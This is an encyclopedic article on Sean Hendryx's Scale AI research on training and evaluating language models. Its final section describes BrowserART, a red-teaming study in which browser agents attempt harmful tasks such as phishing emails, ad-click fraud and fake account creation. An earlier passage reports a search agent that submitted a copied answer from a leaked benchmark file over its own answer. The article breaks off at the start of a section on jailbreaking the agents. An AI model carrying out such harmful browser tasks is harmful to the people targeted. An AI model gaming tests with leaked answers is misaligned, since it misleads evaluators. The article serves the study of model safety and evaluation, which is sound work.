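# Sean Hendryx's research on AI evaluation and agent red-teaming at Scale AI

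## Sean Hendryx's career and his research on training language models

Sean Hendryx is a machine learning researcher who led generative AI research teams at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. His published work there mostly concerns large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from text and produce text in reply. Some papers describe ways to train these models to reason, write code and carry out tasks. Others measure what the models can do and which requests they refuse. One of these, the 2024 study BrowserART, found that models that refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out when operating a web browser.

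### Career and place on the papers

Hendryx took two master's degrees at the University of Arizona, one focused on machine learning and one on remote sensing. He describes himself on his homepage as the first engineer at Explorer AI, which made maps for autonomous vehicles. Standard Cognition bought the company, and he then worked there on software that recognises human poses and actions in video. According to his entry in The Org's staff directory, he worked at Standard Cognition from January 2019 to May 2022 and then joined Scale AI.

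At Scale, he led the generative AI machine learning team. He also ran the teams that built detectors for spam and cheating, and models that check the quality of the company's data. He appears to have left by November 2025, since Scale Labs' *Papers* lists his contribution to a benchmark called ResearchRubrics as work conducted "while at Scale AI". However, his undated homepage still lists the Scale job as current. No later job has been found, and neither has any personal statement by him on AI risk or regulation.

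The last author listed on a machine learning paper is usually the project's senior researcher. Hendryx is the last author of ToolComp, a test of tool use, and of two 2025 papers about training with hints. He shares senior authorship of a 2024 paper on reward models. He is eighth of the twelve names on BrowserART, one of which is a collective, "Scale Red Team".

Scale AI has a commercial interest in research results that show a need for better data or harder tests. It calls itself the leading "data and evaluation partner for frontier AI companies" in a job advertisement, *VP, Research*, and says in an overview of its research that the findings feed directly into the evaluation products it sells. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Within days, OpenAI was ending its work with Scale, as reported in Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing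 out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025), although an OpenAI spokesperson said the wind-down had begun before the deal. Francis deSouza, a former Google Cloud executive, became Scale's chief executive in July 2026. Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) interprets the appointment as a turn towards selling AI to businesses.

### Reward models and refusal training

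After its first round of training, an LLM has learned only to continue text. Developers then put it through post-training, which shapes how it answers. At the time of Hendryx's early Scale papers, the dominant method was reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score replies. The LLM then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the LLM to make high-scoring replies more likely.

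Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, can use the same method. If someone asks for help with a crime, raters prefer the reply that declines. The reward model learns to score refusals above compliance for requests of that kind, and the LLM learns to refuse them. How far this behavior generalizes depends partly on what the raters saw. In Helpful-Harmless, a widely used dataset of such comparisons, they saw conversations that involved no browser or other tool.

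A standard reward model scores only the complete reply. If a solution to a maths problem goes wrong in its third line, the score gives no hint of where. Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, changed the training so that the model also judges unfinished replies. As a reward model reads, it computes a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) that represents the text up to that point. The new method takes a good reply and a bad reply to one prompt and does two things with these representations:

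- It picks an earlier and a later point in the good reply and makes their representations more alike.
- It picks a point in the good reply and a point in the bad one and makes their representations less alike.

This is a contrastive objective, and the researchers added it to the ordinary training on preferences. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, the ordinary part minimises

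$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred reply scores well above the rejected one. Because the score comes from the same representations that the contrastive part shapes, the two kinds of training affect each other. Afterwards one can take a half-written reply and measure how closely its representation resembles the average for good replies. That similarity serves as an estimate of how likely the reply is to end well. The method needs no labels beyond the usual comparisons of whole replies.

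The new reward model was better at telling right solutions to maths problems from wrong ones. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, rose by about 0.05 and 0.09 on the two benchmarks whose training problems the model had seen, and by 0.04 on average on five others. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The researchers also used the model's estimates for unfinished replies to filter attempts at problems in the MATH benchmark. They took 50 attempts at each problem, discarded those whose estimate fell below zero, and chose the answer by a vote among the remaining attempts. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 59.6%. Stopping each discarded attempt at its first negative estimate would have saved about 55% of the tokens.

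The benefit was smaller when Nath and colleagues used the new reward model to train an LLM. Its accuracy on maths benchmarks was only 1.7% higher on average than with a standard reward model. They suggest this was partly because a different LLM had written the example solutions. On Helpful-Harmless, the new reward model agreed with the human choice in 70.5% of pairs, against 68.2% for the standard one. Some of the remaining disagreement is probably noise in the ratings, but an LLM that learns to refuse from this reward model is still learning from a signal that differs from the raters' choices in almost 30% of pairs.

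### Searching over plans

Post-training can reduce the benefit of letting a model try a problem many times. Researchers measure success over repeated attempts with pass@k, the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. For the LLMs of 2024, pass@200 was often only modestly higher than pass@1, because their attempts resembled each other. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, trace this in part to training that rewards a single correct answer. One coding model they tested, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, had a much better pass@1 after post-training than before it, but with enough attempts the version without post-training solved more problems.

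Repeated attempts at a program tended to differ in small details but share the same wrong idea. Two experiments with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, suggested that success depended on the idea. In the first, the researchers gave the model a short description of a correct solution. Even ten tokens of description raised its success rate significantly. In the second, the model wrote five solution sketches for each of 75 problems, then 25 programs from each sketch. The share of programs that worked for a given sketch tended towards either 0% or 100%.

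PlanSearch, the method that Wang and colleagues built on this finding, therefore forces variety at the level of ideas:

1. The model lists a few observations about the problem, typically three to six.
2. The software forms every combination of at most two of them, including the empty one. Four observations give 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 combinations.
3. For each combination, the model derives further observations, and the software combines these in the same way.
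4. The model turns each resulting set into a solution in plain language. It then has to assume that this solution is wrong, criticise it and write another.
5. The model translates each solution into pseudocode and then into Python.

This usually produces 300 to 400 programs per problem. Many of the observations are wrong, but that does little harm because their only purpose is to make the model try different approaches.

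The main test was LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. It was restricted to problems published between May and September 2024 so that the best-performing model could not have seen them in training. The scores below are percentages of problems solved.

| Model | One attempt | 200 plain attempts | 200 attempts with PlanSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0 | 53.3 | 64.9 |
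| GPT-4o | 41.3 | 60.6 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4 | 53.2 | 70.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3 | 55.6 | 77.0 |
| o1-mini | 69.5 | 90.8 | 91.3 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 77.0% is fairly compared with the 55.6% that the same model scored with the same number of plain attempts. The paper's abstract compares the 77.0% with DeepSeek-Coder-V2's 41.4% with one attempt and GPT-4o's 60.6% with 200 plain attempts. Those were the best scores at each number of attempts among the models without built-in search.

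Pass@200 also makes any method look better than it is, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 200 programs is correct, even if the method can't identify which one. For code, the few public example tests that come with programming problems partly solve this. Discarding programs that failed those tests brought PlanSearch to 77.1% with only 20 submissions. Without that filter, PlanSearch often lowered pass@1, because a wider spread of ideas makes any particular idea less likely.

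All these figures are now out of date, and the reason was already visible in the last row of the table. OpenAI's o1-mini had learned to reason at length before answering, and PlanSearch raised its score by only half a point. Wang and colleagues thought the variety should come from training in the first place.

### Learning from rare success

In maths and programming, developers often don't need a reward model, because a program can check the result by comparing a maths answer with the known one or by running tests on code. This kind of check is called a verifiable reward, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became the standard way to train reasoning models.

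The method works poorly on hard problems. In one common algorithm, GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt receives credit according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so no attempt receives any credit and the model learns nothing from the problem.

In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) first examined what models learn from this kind of training. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and divided the newly solved problems into those the untrained model could solve in at least one of 16 attempts and those it failed every time. At every size, most of the progress came from the first group, so training mainly taught the models to solve in one attempt what they could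 already solve in 16 (turning pass@16 into pass@1). The split depends on the choice of 16, since a model that fails 16 times may succeed on the hundredth try. Still, the result shows why problems with no successful attempt are a bottleneck.

Their remedy, called Guide, gives the model a hint only if all its unaided attempts at a problem have failed. GPT-4o wrote a hint for each problem from a human solution. The hints point to a useful concept or approach without giving the solution away, and the model must still work out the whole solution itself.

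The difficulty is that a model trained this way might come to depend on hints that it will not have later. Guide deals with this by reweighting. For each token $o_t$ of a solution written with a hint $h$ to a question $q$, the update uses the ratio

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(o_t \mid q,\, o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t \mid q,\, h,\, o_{<t})}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the token, and $o_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The hint appears only in the lower half, which describes how the solution came about. The upper half, which training pushes up for successful solutions, is the probability of writing the same thing with no hint in view. There is a limit to what this can do. In the researchers' analysis the extra progress on a problem is proportional to $p(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the chance of solving it unaided and $k$ the number of attempts. Hints help with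 problems that the model usually fails. If $p$ is zero, the term vanishes.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, Guide reached an average pass@1 of 51.0% over seven maths benchmarks, against 49.3% for plain GRPO. With a 32-billion-parameter model and room for longer answers, Guide reached 56.3% and GRPO 52.9%. When the smaller model received hints on every problem, its average dropped to 41.0%.

The evidence for gains over plain GRPO is weaker than the averages suggest. Just over half of the larger model's improvement comes from one benchmark, the 2024 AIME competition, which has only 30 problems. When the smaller model was also allowed longer answers, the advantage nearly disappeared (49.6% against 49.3%).

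Success is rarer still for agents, which are language models that use tools to work towards a goal in repeated steps. A mistake at any step can ruin the outcome. In *Agent-RLVR*, Da, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to software engineering. They assembled 817 training tasks, each with a real code repository, a description of a bug or missing feature, and tests to check whether a fix works. The agent first tried each task without help. If it failed, a teacher model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used the error message and the correct fix to write a hint containing a short plan, a comment on what had gone wrong, and the place in the code to change. The agent then tried again. With hints, an average of 165 of the 817 attempts succeeded, up from 138.

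Training then used pairs of attempts at the same task, one that passed the tests and one that failed. The algorithm made the agent more likely to produce the passing attempt and less likely to produce the failing one when given only the task description, again without the hint. The finished agent worked without a teacher.

Hint-based training raised the share of issues that a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model solved at the first attempt from 9.4% to 22.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real software issues. With a reward model that picked the best of 32 proposed fixes, it reached 27.8%. Most of the first-attempt gain did not depend on the hints, since the same training without them gave 19.8% and imitating successful attempts gave 20.8%. Da and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 3.5 points on these scores, so the ranking of the three methods is uncertain. The evidence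 for the hints is better when the model makes 32 attempts per issue. At least one fix worked for 38.4% of issues with hint-based training and 34.2% without hints. The training data also included attempts by Claude, so the Qwen model may have learned partly by copying a stronger model.

In an essay on the two June 2025 papers, Hendryx and Matthew Siegel predict that the most advanced systems will learn from verifiable rewards combined with feedback in plain language from other agents. They argue that an agent's chance of reaching a goal unaided falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and that a well-placed hint makes the search manageable. They also expect teacher and student to improve together, but the experiments did not test this. In both papers, only the student learned while the teacher stayed fixed.

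The essay also calls for "unhackable" rewards, which a system cannot earn without doing the task properly. Unit tests only approximate this. Wang and colleagues used expanded versions of two older coding benchmarks because the originals had too few tests to rule out shortcuts. Unit tests also check only whether code works, so they don't teach an agent which tasks to decline. Any tendency to refuse has to come from another part of its training.

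## What benchmark scores measure: GSM1k, ToolComp, Humanity's Last Exam and EnigmaEval

The gains from PlanSearch, Guide and Agent-RLVR were all measured on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. A benchmark score is evidence of an ability only if the model has not seen the answers, both its reasoning and its result are sound, and the test is hard enough and free of mistakes. Several papers that Hendryx co-authored at Scale AI examine these conditions. Besides GSM1k, ToolComp and EnigmaEval, he worked on two later benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro for software engineering and ResearchRubrics for research reports.

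### Memorised questions

LLMs learn from internet text, which can include benchmark questions and their answers, a problem researchers call contamination. Developers try to filter this material out, but outsiders usually can't check how well they did it. Outsiders can instead write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether a model scores lower on them.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k, a public set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Their new set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems. A lower score on GSM1k would mean little if its problems were harder, so the team put much of its effort into matching the two sets. Human writers, working without any language model, read three GSM8k problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote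 a new problem that took that many steps. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem for which their answer differed from it. This step and a quality audit reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. The team dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8k, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

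The match appears to be close:

- Annotators tried to spot the one GSM1k problem in a group with four from GSM8k. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, another group of annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models whose training data predate GSM8k, did about equally well on both sets.

If anything, GSM1k is slightly easier, so a drop in a model's score probably understates how much the public problems had flattered it.

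The largest drop was 8%, according to the paper's November 2024 revision, which updated the figure from the original May version. Microsoft's Phi models and the Mistral models lost accuracy at almost every size. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, did about as well on the new problems as on the old ones. Even the models that lost accuracy had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which is over 25 times its size.

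To find out whether memorisation caused the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model found the text of the GSM8k test questions. A model usually gives a higher probability to text it has seen in training. For a text of $c$ characters made up of tokens $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the measure is

$$\frac{1}{c} \sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Dividing by the number of characters makes models that split text into different tokens comparable. Models that found GSM8k more probable did tend to lose more accuracy on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, on a scale where 1 would mean that the two orderings agree perfectly.

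The exceptions suggest that memorisation is only part of the explanation. One of the models whose scores dropped most, a version of Mistral trained on maths with a reward model, assigned GSM8k a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose public training data contain a few GSM8k problems, assigned it a high probability, but their scores barely dropped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also raise a score indirectly, by training on data that resemble the benchmark or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it. A filter for copied questions would not detect either practice.

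An agent with web search can also find the answers during the test. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a Scale AI paper that Hendryx did not co-write, studied three Perplexity search agents on benchmarks including Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. On about 3.4% of these questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test, with answers, from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the answer in the copy and submitted the copied one.

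When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy fell by about 15% on the affected questions and by roughly half a percentage point over the whole test. This is small, but the leading models on HLE are sometimes only a point or two apart. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never opened a Hugging Face link, possibly because their search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

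Scores on HLE also fell when Han and colleagues limited the search to pages older than the benchmark. Newer pages outside the blocked site may have given answers away too, though some may simply have contained useful knowledge. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) extends the definition of contamination to weaker clues, such as search results that reveal which benchmark a question comes from.

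### Right answers by wrong steps

A final answer can be right even if an earlier step was wrong. An agent's steps matter regardless of its final answer, because each one may be an action with consequences.

*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) tests both an agent's result and the steps it took to get there. In each of its 485 tasks, the agent must use several tools in sequence, and each call depends on the results of earlier ones. For example, an agent might have to search the web for the date of an event, look up the weather on that day and use it in a calculation. For 287 tasks, the agent has 11 tools, including a calculator, stock prices, historical weather and Wikipedia. The other 198 allow only Google search and Python, which ordinary chatbots usually have. The team excluded harmful requests, so unlike BrowserART, ToolComp measures whether an agent can do a task rather than whether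 it refuses one.

People and a model produced the step labels together:

1. The model, FireFunction-V1, wrote a plan of which tools to use and in what order. A human annotator corrected the plan where necessary.
2. The model took one step, which consisted of a thought, a choice of tool and an input for the tool.
3. The annotator marked each of these parts as correct or incorrect, and rewrote any incorrect part.
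4. The model continued from the corrected step until it reached the answer.

This process produced a valid route to the answer for every task and 1,731 step labels. As a final check, the team reviewed every task on which four strong models all disagreed with the reference answer, since that could mean the task was hard or the label was wrong.

OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest, getting 61.8% of final answers correct. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 58%, but the margins of error were more than four points, so these results don't establish that o1-preview is better. Nine of the 16 models scored below 50%.

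In a second test, each model saw a faulty step and its human correction and had to pick the better one. Models that did well on this test also tended to get more final answers right (correlation 0.63), but there were clear exceptions. Llama 3.1 405B picked the better step more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (71.6% against 66.5%) but got far fewer final answers right (46.2% against 58.0%). Recognising a good step is a different skill from producing one. Neither test measures how often a model reaches a right answer through a wrong step.

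Nath and colleagues also used ToolComp to compare outcome-supervised reward models, which learn from labels on whole attempts, with process-supervised ones, which learn from labels on each step. They trained both kinds on synthetic tasks, with GPT-4o in place of the human annotator. Each reward model then chose the best of 30 attempts by a small Llama model at a ToolComp task. The process-supervised model's choice was correct 42.7% of the time, and the outcome-supervised model's 23.9%. When the attempts came from a version of Llama with extra training on tool use, the process-supervised model reached 60.3%, about 11 percentage points ahead of the outcome-supervised model.

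This large advantage depends on how the step scores are combined into one score for the attempt. The 60.3% comes from taking the highest step score. With the lowest score, the average or the product, accuracy was between 23% and 26%, well below the outcome-supervised model. Nath and colleagues explain that the lowest score and the average penalise an agent that makes a mistake and then recovers. The highest score usually belongs to a late step, which is a good sign that the attempt succeeded. The winning method is therefore closer to judging the outcome than to judging each step. It can rank an attempt highly despite a bad step in the middle, which makes it poorly suited to catching harmful actions along the way. The researchers also compared these variants on ToolComp itself, so the winner's margin may be somewhat inflated.

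### Hard tests and wrong answer keys

By the time HLE appeared in January 2025, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, so MMLU scores did little to distinguish them. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, designed HLE to be much harder. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) lists an organising team that includes Dan Hendrycks of CAIS but not Sean Hendryx, who is a different person.

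Around a thousand experts contributed questions to Humanity's Last Exam in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Some questions include images. Each has a short or multiple-choice answer that a program can grade and that a quick web search should not turn up. One round of review produced a shortlist, and organisers and outside experts then decided on each question. This left 2,700 public questions. The team later cut the set to 2,500 in response to user complaints and to remove questions that a search could answer. It also keeps a private set of equally difficult questions.

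The first scores were very low: a web summary with the paper's title, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), gives 2.7% for GPT-4o, 8% for OpenAI's o1 and 8.5% for DeepSeek-R1. These figures overstate how far the models were from expert knowledge in general, because the organisers sought questions that models of the time failed. Scores then rose quickly, and by August 2026 Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* with 55.5% on the 2,158 questions without images. Scale Labs has since added a leaderboard called HLE (Diamond), where the top score is 60.6%.

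Some of this rise may not reflect greater knowledge. A commentary from the University of Sydney (2026) objects that developers tune their models to the test, much like students cramming for an exam. The private questions can be used to check this, by the same logic as GSM1k, because a model tuned to the public questions should do worse on the private ones.

In July 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI for science, estimated that about 30% of the reference answers to HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. According to the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the benchmark's team reproduced part of this finding and said it hoped to start revising the benchmark continuously. Other researchers published a corrected edition, *HLE-Verified* (2026), and found that the flawed questions distort measurements of models' accuracy and of how well their confidence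 matches their results.

Reviewers were still finding errors in September 2026. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 HLE physics questions, 16 of which had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. All 99 were text-only and required several steps of reasoning, so the figure can't be applied to HLE as a whole, and neither can FutureHouse's.

The way the questions were chosen may have made such errors more common. If organisers look for questions that models get wrong, a question with a wrong answer key will easily be selected, because even a model that solves it will be marked wrong. Wrong keys also limit how high a model can score without cheating. On those 99 physics questions, a model that made no mistakes would score about 84%, while an agent that copied the answers from a leaked file would score 100%.

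### Puzzles without instructions

EnigmaEval, which Scale, CAIS and MIT released in February 2025 with Hendryx as a co-author, uses puzzles from puzzle hunts, competitions in which teams solve long chains of puzzles. Unlike HLE's difficult questions, these puzzles often don't state what the solver has to find, and they rarely include instructions.

The first version of Scale Labs' *EnigmaEval* had 1,184 puzzles from eight sources, and the open edition of July 2026 has 1,161. The sources include the MIT Mystery Hunt, a famously difficult annual event, and Puzzled Pint, which is aimed at casual players. *EnigmaEval* divides the puzzles into two levels. The normal level ranges from beginners' puzzles to those from advanced competitions. Hard puzzles take five or more complex steps, with few chances to check whether one is on the right track.

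A small invented example, much easier than a real one, shows where the difficulty lies. The sheet has the title "Over the Rainbow" and four lines:

- Let's yell, Owen
- Don Ottavio, let go
- Guests are dancing
- Ogres or angels

The puzzle has no instructions, and the clue is its title. Each line hides a colour that runs across the gap between two words: yellow in "yell, Owen", violet in "Ottavio, let", red in "are dancing" and orange in "or angels". Putting the lines in rainbow order (red, orange, yellow, violet) makes the first letters of the lines spell GOLD. Each step is trivial once the solver knows what to do. But a solver who recognises Don Ottavio as a character in a Mozart opera might start looking for other operas, which would lead nowhere, and nothing on the sheet would reveal the mistake. *PuzzleWorld*, another benchmark of puzzle-hunt problems, relates this search for a hidden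 structure to scientific discovery and investigative work.

EnigmaEval presents each puzzle in two formats, the original document and a version that people transcribed into plain text and separate images. A model that solves only the transcribed version probably had trouble reading the original page, while a model that fails on both more likely had trouble with the reasoning. A program compares only the final answer with the solution, so a model gets no credit for working out part of the method.

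The best models of early 2025 solved about 7% of the normal puzzles and none of the hard ones, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). On Scale's leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 now leads with 39.3%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 37.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 36.8%. The margins of error are almost three points, so the three are practically tied. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that the leaderboard score combines the normal and hard puzzles. The score therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the hard ones.

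Contamination is a concern for EnigmaEval too, because the team collected the puzzles and their solutions from the hunts' own online archives, which could have been included in models' training data. Scale at first kept its dataset private, partly to protect the test, but published it in full in July 2026, making contamination easier still. No one appears to have written a comparable set of new puzzles to check for contamination, as GSM1k did for GSM8k. Writing 1,000 puzzles of equal difficulty would be far more work than writing arithmetic problems.

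### Benchmarks built on open problems

In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) point out that even the hardest exams consist of problems that somebody has already solved. They propose benchmarks whose goals are worth achieving in themselves, so that a better score also advances the field. Such benchmarks have no answer key that could leak or contain errors, and no maximum score.

Their example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on one machine with eight GPUs. Since June 2024, participants had cut the time from 45 minutes to just under three. Jin and colleagues built software in which an LLM keeps rewriting the training program:

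1. The software picks an earlier program and shows it to the LLM, together with other good or unusual ones and their results.
2. The LLM proposes a change. After the first 20 rounds, it has to describe an idea in words before it writes any code, much as in PlanSearch.
3. The software runs the new program, measures its speed and accuracy, and stores it for later rounds.

An LLM could cheat by making the task easier, so the software keeps the training and test data fixed and inserts its own formula for measuring error. The researchers accept that this also rules out legitimate improvements to the formula.

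OpenAI's o3 went through about 900 programs and reduced the record from 175.2 to 172.68 seconds, mainly by storing some of the model's large tables of numbers at lower precision. This 1.4% improvement is modest, and the paper gives no margin of error for it, but the general idea has since become more plausible. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents solutions to two open problems in black hole physics as evidence of what its new models can do.

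The main objection is that a good research target can be a poor way to compare models. In shorter runs of 50 rounds, Claude Sonnet 4 was fastest at 173.28 seconds, followed by GPT-5 Thinking at 174.48 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 174.78. But most of Claude's programs didn't work, and Jin and colleagues think GPT-5 might have overtaken it in a longer run. So the ranking depends on how much computing time each model gets and on the software around it. Every new record also changes the starting point for the next model. Jin and colleagues regard comparisons between models as a by-product, but a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs them, including on tasks where nobody wants models to improve.

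## BrowserART: do models that refuse in chat also refuse as browser agents?

BrowserART (Browser Agent Red teaming Toolkit) is a set of 100 harmful tasks for browser agents, which read web pages and click, type and navigate in a browser. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. BrowserART tests whether models that developers have trained to refuse harmful requests in chat also refuse them as browser agents. An agent should refuse all 100 tasks, so a lower score is better.

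*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, October 2024) reported the first results. The team came from Scale AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the AI security company Gray Swan AI. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025), the version for the machine learning conference ICLR, reported the same scores and added a control experiment.

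Earlier safety tests mostly checked whether a model would write harmful text. An agent can also do harm through a series of individually innocent actions, such as trying one password after another, or by sending a message that a chatbot could only draft.

### The tasks

Every task has a chat version and a browser version. In one chat version, the user asks for an email that persuades someone to reveal their social security number. In the browser version, the user also names a recipient, and the agent starts on an email page where it can send the message. The researchers changed the wording as little as possible, mainly adding details so that the agent could finish the task without asking questions.

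There are two kinds of task:

- **Harmful content (47 tasks).** The agent has to write something harmful and spread it, usually by email or on social media. The team adapted 41 of these from HarmBench and AirBench 2024, two existing collections of harmful chat requests, and wrote six itself.
- **Harmful interaction (53 tasks).** The harm lies in what the agent does on a website, such as clicking an advert over and over to commit fraud, or opening an account under a false identity. The team wrote 40 of these and adapted 13.

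To avoid harming real people, the researchers built 40 imitation websites with the help of a language model. The sites include copies of Gmail and Twitter, a visa application form and a hospital database, and 77 of the tasks use them. The other 23 start from Google Search or from sites without real users, and the researchers watched those runs so they could step in.

The imitation sites have only the functions a task needs, so they are simpler than real ones. Chiang (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable than Standalone LLMs?*, warns that tests on mock-up websites could mislead. It isn't obvious whether they would overstate or understate the risk. A simple page makes a harmful task easier to carry out, but a model might also behave differently if it recognises the page as a fake.

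Before publication, the team informed the companies behind the models and the developers of the agent software. It then released the tasks, which lets others repeat the test but exposes BrowserART to the kind of contamination GSM1k was designed to detect.

### How the agents ran and how the team scored them

Kumar and colleagues tested eight models, all 2024 versions that newer models have since replaced. Four were from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, o1-preview and o1-mini) and two from Anthropic (Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The others were Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

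Each model ran in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, which is software that lets a model act as an agent. At each step, OpenHands gives the model the task, a text outline of the current page with its buttons and input boxes, and a record of the agent's actions so far. The model replies with some reasoning and an action, such as clicking a button or filling in a box. OpenHands then carries out the action and returns the updated page.

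An agent that can't use a browser would look safe, so the researchers tested whether each agent could complete ten harmless tasks. Agents built on the OpenHands scaffold completed them all, but those built on SeeAct failed some, so all the results come from OpenHands. The results may not hold for other scaffolds, particularly those in which the model takes screenshots as input.

The score is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful tasks that the model or agent attempts. GPT-4o judged 90 of the 100 tasks. It read what the agent had typed for the harmful-content tasks, and the record of the agent's steps for most of the harmful-interaction tasks. According to the conference version, simple counters on the websites scored the remaining ten, for example by counting more than three login attempts as harmful. The 2024 version doesn't mention counters but has identical scores, so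 it is unclear whether the counters changed any result.

BrowserART tests whether agents refuse, so an attempt counts toward the attack success rate (ASR) even if it fails, for instance if the agent writes malicious code that doesn't run. If a website recorded no completed action, GPT-4o judged the agent's written reasoning instead. An ASR of 74% therefore doesn't mean that 74% of the harmful acts would have succeeded on the real internet.

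Kumar and colleagues checked some of the judge's decisions by hand and found both false positives and false negatives. They considered these errors too small to affect the main finding but published no error rate. Invariant Labs' *Enhancing Browser Agent Safety with Guardrails* (2025) gives an example from a later run, in which the judge recorded a successful attack even though a separate safety check had stopped the agent before it did anything harmful.

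### Results for plain requests

In the main experiment, the researchers used what they call a direct ask, a plain request with no technique for getting round the model's training. The table gives the ASR for direct asks in chat and in the browser. The last column adds the tasks that an agent attempted only after people had reworded the request.

| Model | Chat, direct ask | Agent, direct ask | Agent, with human rewording |
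|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 74 | 98 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 8 | 67 | 99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 25 | 65 |
| o1-mini | 5 | 24 | 84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 22 | 70 |
| o1-preview | 4 | 13 | 63 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2 | 11 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | 10 | 73 |

All eight models attempted more harmful tasks as agents than in chat, but the difference varied widely. The abstract's summary, that models refuse in chat but not as agents, fits GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo. The other six attempted at most a quarter of the tasks as agents.

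A model's chat score was a poor predictor of its agent score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest chat score, but as an agent it attempted twice as many tasks as Claude 3 Opus.

BrowserART has only 100 tasks, so small differences in score are weak evidence. Treating the tasks as a random sample gives a margin of error of about nine points for a score of 74% and six points for a score of 10%. The order of the three safest agents could easily be due to chance, but GPT-4o's rise of 62 points is too large for that.

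GPT-4o complied with more requests for harmful content as a browser agent than in chat, even though a chatbot can also write such content. Its agent made 74 harmful attempts. At most 53 of these were harmful interactions, so at least 21 were harmful content. In chat, GPT-4o complied with only 12 requests of both kinds together. A chatbot's inability to take actions such as clicking on an advert may partly explain its low score on harmful interactions, but it can't explain the difference in harmful content.

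The objection is stronger for the o1, Claude and Llama agents, which refused most of the harmful-content tasks. Most of the tasks they did attempt were harmful interactions. But every agent attempted at least one task involving a fake identity and at least one involving writing content for cybercrime.

### Jailbreaking the agents

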